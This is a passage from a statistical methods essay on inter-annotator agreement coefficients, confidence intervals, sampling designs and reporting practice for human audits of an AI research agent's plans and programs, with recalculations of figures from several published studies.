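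Kappa and AC1 can differ widely on the same ratings. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, including whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the high prevalence of one category rather than to poor agreement, and suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate.

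According to the published totals, the three evaluators used the label "community" 4, 0 and 6 times, and all three agreed on 48 of 57 trials (84 percent). Since one of them never used "community", those 48 must all be trials with individual randomisation. The ten "community" labels therefore fall on the other nine trials, so one trial received two of them and the other eight received one each. Counted over all pairs of evaluators, agreement on "community" was 10 percent. These labels were too unreliable for finding the community trials, and the kappa of 0.04 was a better indication of this than the 84 percent agreement.

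Specific agreement on a rare label often depends on a few items, so auditors should report the counts beside the percentage. Planted faults provide more cases, but auditors should calculate agreement on them separately. In the earlier example, adding faulty programs until they made up half the batch would have raised kappa from 0.42 to 0.90 without any change in the annotators.

### More than two annotators and missing labels

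With three or more annotators, the usual approach is to average agreement over pairs. If two people call a program faithful and a third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so the program scores 1/3. This is the lowest possible score with three annotators and two labels, because at least two annotators must choose the same label.

Researchers commonly use Fleiss's kappa for three or more annotators. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, as Klein points out. Anthony Conger published an extension of Cohen's kappa in 1980. AC1 and Brennan and Prediger's coefficient also have versions for any number of annotators.

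A third annotator also makes it possible to estimate how much the coefficient would change with different annotators. The method that Klein describes recalculates the coefficient with one annotator left out each time, which requires at least three annotators.

Audits often have uneven numbers of labels per item, as in AutoDiscovery, where one to three annotators labeled each pair of hypotheses. An item with a single label can't contribute to observed agreement. Gwet's later framework still uses it to estimate how common each label is, while Krippendorff's alpha excludes it. The measures also weight the remaining items differently. Suppose three people split two to one on one pair, and two people agree on another. Averaging over items gives (1/3 + 1) / 2 = 67 percent. Alpha gives more weight to the item with more labels, so its observed agreement is (3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 60 percent before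 the small-sample correction.

Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, consider Fleiss's kappa unsuitable when labels are missing and recommend alpha instead. However, no coefficient can correct a sample in which labels are not missing at random. For example, if a third person labels only the items on which the first two disagreed, the extra labels all come from hard cases. That person is adjudicating, so the audit should calculate agreement from only the first two people's labels.

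### What to do with "Unsure"

If annotators can answer "Unsure", researchers must decide how to count those answers, and their decision can change the measured agreement. Suppose two annotators label 100 programs. Both answer "yes" for 90 programs and "no" for 2. For 3 programs, one answers "yes" and the other "no". For the remaining 5, one answers "yes" and the other "Unsure".

- If "Unsure" is a label of its own, observed agreement is 92 percent.
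- If it counts as a missing label, agreement is 92 out of 95, or 97 percent.
- If it lies halfway between "yes" and "no" and earns half credit, agreement is 94.5 percent.

Treating "Unsure" as missing makes agreement look best because it removes the hardest programs. Half credit makes sense if the annotator has read everything and finds the case borderline, but not if a log file is missing, because it would then record missing evidence as partial faithfulness. The safest choice is usually to keep "Unsure" as a separate label, report how often each annotator used it, and give the result without those items as a second figure. Auditors who only want to know which programs need another look can also combine "Unsure" with "no".

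### Ordered ratings and checklists

Some audits rate how serious a deviation is, for example as none, minor, major or fatal. Confusing "none" with "minor" is a smaller disagreement than confusing "none" with "fatal", so Jacob Cohen introduced a weighted kappa in 1968 that gives partial credit:

weight = 1 − (distance between the ratings / largest possible distance)^k.

The exponent k is 1 for linear weights and 2 for quadratic weights. On a four-point scale, ratings one step apart get a weight of 0.67 under linear weighting and 0.89 under quadratic weighting, and ratings two steps apart get 0.33 and 0.56. The weights apply to both observed and chance agreement. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

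Quadratic weights penalize near misses very little. If annotators give the same rating to 90 of 100 programs and are one step apart on the other 10, weighted observed agreement is 99 percent. But a single step on the scale may separate a harmless deviation from one that changes what the program tests. An audit should therefore also divide the scale at that step and report agreement on the resulting yes-or-no label.

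Annotators may instead tick every fault they find on a checklist, in which case joint blanks, the faults that no annotator ticks, can dominate the result. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three people marked four news sentences for 31 types of bias, 20 of which nobody used. AC1 was 0.90 with the full list and 0.65 without the 20 unused types, while a coefficient similar to Scott's pi was 0.23 both times. An auditor could therefore raise AC1 by adding faults that never occur. Menzner and Leidner advise fixing the list in advance and reporting agreement for each item on it. Joint blanks do count as evidence of agreement if annotators checked for each fault.

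### When every label is the same

If both annotators accept every program, observed agreement and kappa's chance agreement are both 1. The formula then gives 0 / 0, so kappa is undefined, as are Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha. Brennan and Prediger's coefficient and AC1 are still defined, and equal 1. If only one annotator accepts everything, kappa is zero, however few programs the other rejects.

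Kappa is undefined when the chance term is 1, and software and authors handle this case differently. In his simulation, Gwet replaced a chance term of 1 with 0.99999, which makes kappa 1. In ten of the 48 comparisons reported by Wongpakaran and colleagues, neither clinician diagnosed the disorder in anyone. Their table lists a kappa of 1.00 for all ten, which raises the average even though these comparisons don't show whether the clinicians could recognise the disorder. An audit report should list such kappas as "undefined" and give the counts.

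### Why the verbal scale does not fit AC1

Many papers describe coefficients in words, using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. They also intended the scale for kappa.

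Wongpakaran and colleagues applied the scale to both coefficients. For one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder in 19 patients, kappa was 0.57 ("moderate") and AC1 was 0.75 ("substantial"). Both coefficients were calculated from the same diagnoses, so the higher rating came entirely from the change of formula. Vach and Gerke argue against using the scale for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa and often much higher. On this scale, AC1 would be "almost perfect" for the two annotators who labelled programs at random and "substantial" for the pair with the lowest possible agreement.

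Gwet later proposed accounting for sampling error when labeling a coefficient. As Klein describes it, a researcher starts with the highest category and adds up the probabilities that the true coefficient falls in each one. The category that brings the total above 95 percent becomes the label. An estimate of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.05 would then count as "substantial" instead of "almost perfect". This makes the labels more cautious, but it doesn't give AC1 the same meaning as kappa.

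Fixed cut-offs for kappa and alpha are also a problem. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* that these coefficients reach a threshold such as 0.80 more easily when the labels are evenly divided. A rule that accepts only audits above that value would favour samples with many faulty programs over samples with few, even if annotators were equally careful in both.

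### Measures for each audit task

Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more measures, which should point in the same direction. That advice works poorly for kappa and AC1 in a one-sided batch, where they will diverge because they calculate chance agreement differently. Menzner and Leidner instead recommend naming the main coefficient before the study and using the others to check how much the assumptions matter. This also prevents researchers from choosing the most favorable coefficient afterwards.

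For two annotators, the full table of counts for each label combination is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate every coefficient from it. The measures below should accompany that table.

| Audit task | Measures to report together |
|---|---|
| Is the plan feasible? Is it informative? | For each question: observed agreement, specific agreement on "no", Cohen's kappa |
| Is the code faithful? | Observed agreement, specific agreement on "unfaithful", Cohen's kappa; separately, recall and false alarms on programs with known answers |
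| Overall consistency when faults are very rare | AC1 with its value under random labelling, specific agreement on the rare label |
| Which single type of fault does the program have? | Table of label combinations, specific agreement for each type, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Which faults on a checklist are present? | Frequency and specific agreement for each fault, alpha for each fault that occurs |
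| Are two hypotheses duplicates, with one to three annotators per pair? | Number of labels per pair, alpha, specific agreement on the rarer label |
| How serious is the deviation? | Weighted kappa or AC2 with the weights stated, agreement at the point where a deviation changes the test |
| How should a set of hypotheses be grouped? | Adjusted Rand index between the annotators' groupings, examples of the groups on which they differ |
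| Any task with an "Unsure" option | Rate of "Unsure" for each annotator, results with and without those items |
| Any task in which all labels are the same | Counts only, with kappa and alpha marked as undefined |

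## Published agreement figures recalculated, and how many items to annotate

Few audits publish the full table of label combinations, but readers can sometimes work it out from the reported figures. Agarwal and colleagues give percentages and coefficients for AutoDiscovery but no counts, so the table worked out here is only a reconstruction.

### The counts behind 0.97 and 0.98

The reconstruction assumes 352 answers about plans and 352 about programs, a number that fits both published shares of Yes answers, 98.58 percent for plans and 98.01 percent for programs. Two annotators would give 352 answers on 176 items, one more than the 175 nodes in the paper. The reconstruction counts every answer that was not Yes as No, which gives five No answers for plans and seven for programs.

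Five No answers are compatible with no plan, one plan or two plans that both annotators rejected. If there was none, they disagreed about five plans, and

observed agreement = 171 / 176 = 0.972

chance agreement = 2 × 0.9858 × 0.0142 = 0.028

AC1 = (0.972 − 0.028) / (1 − 0.028) = 0.971.

The same calculation for every possible split gives:

| Artifact | Rejected by both | Rejected by one | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
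| Plans | 0 | 5 | 0.971 |
| Plans | 1 | 3 | 0.982 |
| Plans | 2 | 1 | 0.994 |
| Programs | 0 | 7 | 0.959 |
| Programs | 1 | 5 | 0.970 |
| Programs | 2 | 3 | 0.982 |
| Programs | 3 | 1 | 0.994 |

The published AC1 of 0.97 for plans fits only the row with no joint rejections. The published 0.98 for programs fits only two joint rejections and three disagreements.

These tables also determine kappa. For plans, it lies between −0.01 and 0, depending on how the five rejections divide between the annotators. For programs, if one annotator rejected four and the other three,

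chance agreement = (172 × 173 + 4 × 3) / 176² = 0.961

kappa = (0.983 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961) = 0.56.

The annotators agreed on rejecting two programs but no plans, so agreement on "no" is 4 / 7 = 57 percent for programs and zero for plans, even though the two AC1 values differ by only 0.01.

The reconstruction assumes a pool of 352. If the figure for plans instead means 139 out of 141, with the unsure ones dropped, an AC1 of 0.97 could come from two joint rejections and four disagreements resolved as valid, and kappa would be 0.49. Publishing the four cell counts of the agreement table would show which reading is correct.

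### What random labels would score

Suppose two annotators never read the plans and independently answer "yes" at random 98.58 percent of the time. Their expected agreement is

0.9858² + 0.0142² = 0.972,

which is the same as in the reconstruction, so their AC1 would also be 0.97.

An AC1 of 0.97 cannot rule out careless annotation, and with so few rejections, no other coefficient could either. The annotators may still have been careful, since two careful people who read 176 valid plans and made five mistakes between them would produce the same table.

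The evidence for the programs is better. Random labels at the published rate would give an AC1 of 0.96 instead of 0.98, but if two annotators rejected four and three programs at random, they would both reject two or more of the same programs only about once in 900 tries. The overlap is therefore unlikely to be chance. The faults themselves may have led both annotators to the same programs, but both also read the agent's own review summary, which may have reported a problem.

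### Why the duplicate figures do not fit together

For duplicates, the published figures are 90.76 percent and an AC1 of 0.75. These cannot both come from one set of equally weighted labels.

If 9.24 percent of labels are "not a duplicate", disagreement is highest when every such label falls on a different pair. With two annotators per pair, each of these labels then produces one disagreement, so the annotators disagree about at most 2 × 9.24 = 18.5 percent of pairs. (The limit is the same with three annotators.) The lowest possible AC1 follows:

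chance agreement = 2 × 0.9076 × 0.0924 = 0.168

AC1 = (0.815 − 0.168) / (1 − 0.168) = 0.78.

One possible explanation is that many pairs had only one annotator. Their labels count towards the 90.76 percent, but there is no second label to compare them with. For example, 56 pairs with one label each and 64 pairs with two would give 184 labels, of which 167 (90.76 percent) could be "duplicate". If 13 of the 17 rejections each fell on a different two-label pair, and the other four on single-label pairs, AC1 for the two-label pairs would be 0.75.

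Majority voting is another possibility. Suppose three people labelled 119 pairs, all three rejected 11 of them, and only one rejected each of another 31. The majority would accept 108 pairs as duplicates, or 90.76 percent, and AC1 would be 0.75. But only 82 percent of the individual labels would be "duplicate".

A reader can trust a "not a duplicate" label more in the case with majority voting, where agreement on that label is 52 percent, than in the case with single annotators, where it is zero.

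### Scientists who rated criticisms of papers

A larger study shows why an audit needs more than one measure. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and machine-written reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first judged whether each criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated the criticism's significance, and they judged the evidence for those rated at least marginally significant.

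Two scientists rated 908 of the criticisms. Because they rated significance only for correct items, the number of items with two significance ratings is also the number that both considered correct. The other counts follow from observed agreement:

| | Criticisms by human reviewers | Criticisms by AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Items with two ratings | 568 | 340 |
| Both "correct" | 470 | 273 |
| Both "not correct" | 11 | 25 |
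| Raters disagree | 87 | 42 |
| Observed agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| AC1 of random labels at the same rates | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Agreement on "not correct" | 20% | 54% |

Observed agreement and AC1 are nearly the same for AI and human reviewers' criticisms. Both measure how often two scientists give the same label, and most labels are "correct". Kappa is much higher for the AI criticisms because the scientists agreed more often about which ones were wrong. When one scientist rejected a human reviewer's criticism, the other also rejected it only one time in five.

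Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between kappa and AC1 to skewed labels and use AC1 as their main measure. Skew explains why kappa is below AC1 in both columns, but it doesn't explain the difference between 0.12 and 0.47, because the labels are about equally skewed (10 percent were "not correct" for human criticisms and 14 percent for AI ones). A more likely reason is that the AI reviewers had to state a claim and quote evidence for it, while human reviewers sometimes ask questions, which are hard to call correct or incorrect.

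The choice of coefficient changes which judgement looks more reliable. Across all doubly rated items, AC1 is higher for correctness (0.82) than for significance (0.44), but kappa is slightly lower for correctness (0.28) than for significance (0.31).

### When annotators disagree, there is often a fault

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise Reddit posts about harm from AI, and two researchers checked 100 of the summaries. They agreed on whether 92 of them were factual. The published kappa of 0.292 and AC1 of 0.910 imply that both researchers rejected two of those 92 as not factual.

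After discussion, the researchers judged seven summaries not factual. If these include the two that both researchers had rejected before discussion, the other five came from the eight disputed summaries, and one researcher had missed the fault in each. The five disputed plans in the AutoDiscovery reconstruction could also all be invalid, or all valid.

Clinical studies have the same problem with rare labels. In *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, Campagna, Lauri and colleagues (2024) had three doctors read scans of 59 patients for infection around an artificial hip or knee. They took the sample size from a published table for kappa, but each doctor found only four or five infections. Agreement on the first reading, measured by AC1, was 0.90, which they call excellent.

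The three doctors made 13 "infected" readings in total, and an AC1 of 0.90 implies that they disagreed about eight patients. Each of those eight received at least one "infected" reading, which leaves at most five readings for the other patients. A unanimous finding of infection requires three, so all three doctors agreed on an infection in at most one patient.

### Intervals for a rate near 100 percent

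An audit that finds four unfaithful programs among 200 estimates a fault rate of 2 percent. The textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n),

which runs from 0.1 to 3.9 percent here. This interval works badly when nearly all items pass. If there are no faults at all, its width is zero, as if the auditor had proved that the agent never makes mistakes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated model evaluations with known success rates and found that, with 100 items, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that coverage could fall to 60 percent or less for high rates and fewer than 50 items.

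The Wilson interval avoids most of this. For x faults among n programs, it is

(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x × (n − x) / n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84).

With four faults among 200 programs, the Wilson interval is (5.92 ± 4.33) / 203.84, or 0.8 to 5.0 percent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses Wilson for yes-or-no data.

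The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, runs from 0.5 to 5.0 percent in this example. Its coverage is always at least 95 percent, so it is often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues consider this a drawback, but the extra caution suits an audit whose main claim is that faults are rare.

When an audit finds no faults, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit of 3/n. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent programs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and this falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. An auditor who finds 150 faithful programs out of 150 can therefore put the limit at 2 percent. (The limit is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided exact interval is about 3.7/n.)

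The rule is common in drug safety, where a trial may record no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. In an audit, the limit applies only to faults that annotators can detect. If annotators catch half of the errors planted in a test, the limit for all faults doubles, from 2 to 4 percent in the example.

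The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. If only 20 of the 150 plans made causal claims, finding no errors in those 20 gives an upper limit of 15 percent on their error rate.

### How many failures an agreement figure needs

A sample large enough to estimate the fault rate can be far too small to estimate agreement about faults. That agreement depends on the items that at least one annotator rejects, and the AutoDiscovery reconstruction has five such plans and five such programs. Applying the Wilson formula to the share of these items that both annotators rejected, then converting the bounds to agreement on "no", gives an interval of 0 to 61 percent for plans and 21 to 87 percent for programs. The intervals overlap so much that the difference between zero agreement for plans and 57 percent for programs may be chance.

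*Development, inter-rater reliability and feasibility of a checklist to assess implementation (Ch-IMP)* shows the same uncertainty in kappa. Two raters applied the checklist to 27 systematic reviews. On an item about leadership, they agreed 89 percent of the time. Kappa was 0.46, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.89, and AC1 was 0.88, with an interval from 0.76 to 1. The narrower interval for AC1 doesn't mean that the study measured agreement on the rare label any better.

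To estimate agreement on "unfaithful" within about ten percentage points, an audit needs roughly 76 programs that at least one annotator rejects, if about half of those are rejected by both. AutoDiscovery's reconstructed rate of such programs is 5 in 176, so a random sample would have to contain about 2,700 programs to include 76 of them.

| Aim | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Upper limit of 2% on detectable faults, if none turn up | 150 programs |
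| Upper limit of 1%, if none turn up | 300 programs |
| A fault rate of about 2%, within one point | 750 programs |
| Agreement on "unfaithful", within ten points | 76 programs rejected by at least one annotator |
| An annotator's recall of about 90%, within five points | 145 known faults |

The last figure is from Anglin, who stresses that the relevant sample size for recall is the number of true cases. If 2 percent of programs have faults, an audit would need about 7,250 ordinary programs to get 145 faulty ones, so planting errors is the only practical option for most audits.

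### Sampling suspicious programs more heavily

An auditor can find more natural faults by labelling a larger share of the programs that look suspicious. Warning signs include a surprising result, an unexplained drop in the number of rows, or a complaint from the agent's own reviewer that the agent never resolved. The annotators shouldn't know which programs the auditor considered suspicious.

Suppose 60 of the 500 programs in a run look suspicious. The annotators label all 60 and a random 120 of the other 440. After adjudication, 15 of the suspicious programs and one of the ordinary ones turn out to be unfaithful. Each ordinary program in the sample stands for 440 / 120 = 3.67 programs in the run, so

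fault rate = (15 + 3.67 × 1) / 500 = 3.7 percent.

Without weights, the rate would appear to be 16 / 180 = 8.9 percent. Only the ordinary programs contribute sampling uncertainty, and the Wilson interval for 1 in 120 gives an interval of 3.1 to 7.0 percent for the overall rate.

Agreement has to be calculated with the same weights. Suppose both annotators reject the same 10 suspicious programs and disagree about 8 others. Among the ordinary programs, they disagree about 3 and there are none that both reject. Those 3 disagreements represent 11 in the full run, so agreement on "unfaithful" is 20 / (20 + 8 + 11) = 51 percent. Without weights it would be 20 / (20 + 8 + 3) = 65 percent. This design gives the auditor 21 programs that at least one annotator rejected, about twice as many as a random sample of 180 would contain.

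Rowe and colleagues' validation of their filter for Reddit posts shows how much the weights can matter. The filter selected about 575,000 of 5.7 million posts as descriptions of AI harm. Two researchers checked 50 selected and 50 rejected posts. The reported precision of 0.70 and recall of 0.97 imply that 35 of the 50 selected posts and one of the 50 rejected posts described such harm.

But each rejected post in the sample stands for about nine times as many posts as each selected one. Weighting for this gives about 402,000 relevant posts found and about 104,000 missed, so recall is about 80 percent. That figure is very uncertain because the estimate of missed posts depends on a single relevant post among the 50 rejected posts sampled. The interval for 1 in 50 is compatible with recall from 43 to 96 percent.

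### Programs from the same search tree

AutoDiscovery's audited plans and programs all came from one tree, so they are not independent. If the 175 nodes are a random sample from a run of 500, the usual confidence interval is still valid for that run, though somewhat too wide because the annotators saw about a third of its nodes. It isn't valid for runs on other datasets.

For claims about new runs, statisticians use the design effect, the factor by which dependence increases the variance of an estimate. If every run contributes B programs, it is approximately

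design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1),

where ρ measures how much more alike programs from the same run are than programs from different runs. Dividing the sample size by this number gives the effective sample size.

Suppose annotators check 20 programs from each of nine runs and find three faults among the 180. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9, and the effective sample size is 62. A further correction for having only nine runs lowers it to 45. The Wilson interval for the fault rate runs from about 0.2 to 11 percent, compared with 0.6 to 4.8 percent for 180 independent programs.

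Anglin found that Wilson intervals with both corrections had close to the intended coverage in simulations with a ρ of about 0.1. Bowyer and colleagues had found that normal-based intervals failed on small clustered samples even when adjusted for clustering, and recommended a Bayesian model instead. Either approach needs several runs. The correction for the number of runs uses that number minus one, which is zero for a single tree, so no formula can use 175 nodes from one run to produce an estimate for other datasets.

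An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore label fewer programs from each run and include more runs. The report should also state whether each program or each run has equal weight. In the study of peer reviews, 86.0 percent of all criticisms from the lowest-rated human reviewers were correct, but the average of the rates for each paper was 79.1 percent. Kim and colleagues treated the paper as the unit in their main analysis and resampled whole papers to calculate intervals.

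### What annotation costs

The time an audit takes depends mainly on how much an annotator has to read for each label. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited agents that search the web and write reports. To validate their automated evaluator, two annotators with master's degrees in computer science checked 20 complete records of an agent's work. Each record contained about 155 actions and 286 claims, which makes about 8,800 units across the 20 records. At 10 to 20 seconds per unit, one pass takes 25 to 50 person-hours.

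The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on about 3,870 ratings, or about seven minutes per rating, including the time to read the papers. Comparing a program with its plan will often take longer. If it takes 15 minutes, two annotators need 90 hours in total to label 180 programs each. A pilot with another 20 programs adds 10 hours, and spending 30 minutes on each of 11 disagreements adds about six. Outside programmers could do this in a few working weeks.

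An audit can save money by having the second annotator label only part of the sample, as Kim and colleagues did with 27 of their 82 papers. That part should include the suspicious programs and a random selection of the others. If the second annotator sees only programs that the first one rejected, they can correct false alarms but can't catch any faults the first one missed, and the audit can't measure agreement.

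### Independent labels before discussion

Annotators should start with a pilot round on programs that won't count towards the results. They label these independently, discuss their disagreements and revise the written rules. If the pilot shows widespread confusion, they should repeat it with new programs.

Kim and colleagues held no training session, which may partly explain the low agreement on incorrect criticisms. But their figures show how scientists from 25 institutions apply the written instructions without further help. An outside annotator should likewise be able to apply an audit's final instructions without asking the developers.

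In the main round, both annotators label every program in their shared sample without seeing each other's answers or the agent's own review. The researchers running the audit save these labels and calculate agreement before anyone discusses them. Zhan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for the independent labels and 1.0 after discussion. Only the 0.83 measures reliability, because the annotators reached 1.0 by discussing every disagreement until they agreed.

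Discussion is still useful for settling the final labels. It works best if each annotator points to the relevant lines of code and a third person can decide unresolved cases. That person should also check all the items both annotators rejected and a random sample of those both accepted. The audit should record how many first labels changed, and in which direction.

Zhan and colleagues used the final labels to improve their evaluator and repeated the process three times. The share of units with problems fell from 71 percent to 46 percent and then to 4 percent. They apparently used the same 20 records each time, so the last figure may partly reflect tuning to those records. An evaluator revised in response to annotations needs a final test on new material.

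At least one annotator should come from outside the team that built the agent. If the budget covers two outsiders and an insider, auditors can compare agreement between the outsiders with agreement between an outsider and the insider. A much lower acceptance rate among outsiders would suggest that the developers are more lenient.

### A reporting checklist

An audit report should include:

- the agent and model versions, the datasets, the number of runs, and how many programs failed to run
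- how the auditor selected the items, with the number available and the number labelled in each group
- the exact questions, the written rules for borderline cases, and everything the annotators could see
- who the annotators were, whether they helped build the agent, and how long they spent
- the number of items with one, two or more labels, and the full table of first labels, including "Unsure"
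- observed agreement, agreement on the rare label, and the main coefficient chosen in advance, all calculated before discussion
- how the annotators settled disagreements, and how many labels changed
- the final fault rate with a Wilson or exact interval, the weights, and any adjustment for related items
- recall and false alarms on items with known answers, or a statement that the audit did not measure them
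- the individual labels and the artifacts, so that other people can repeat the calculations
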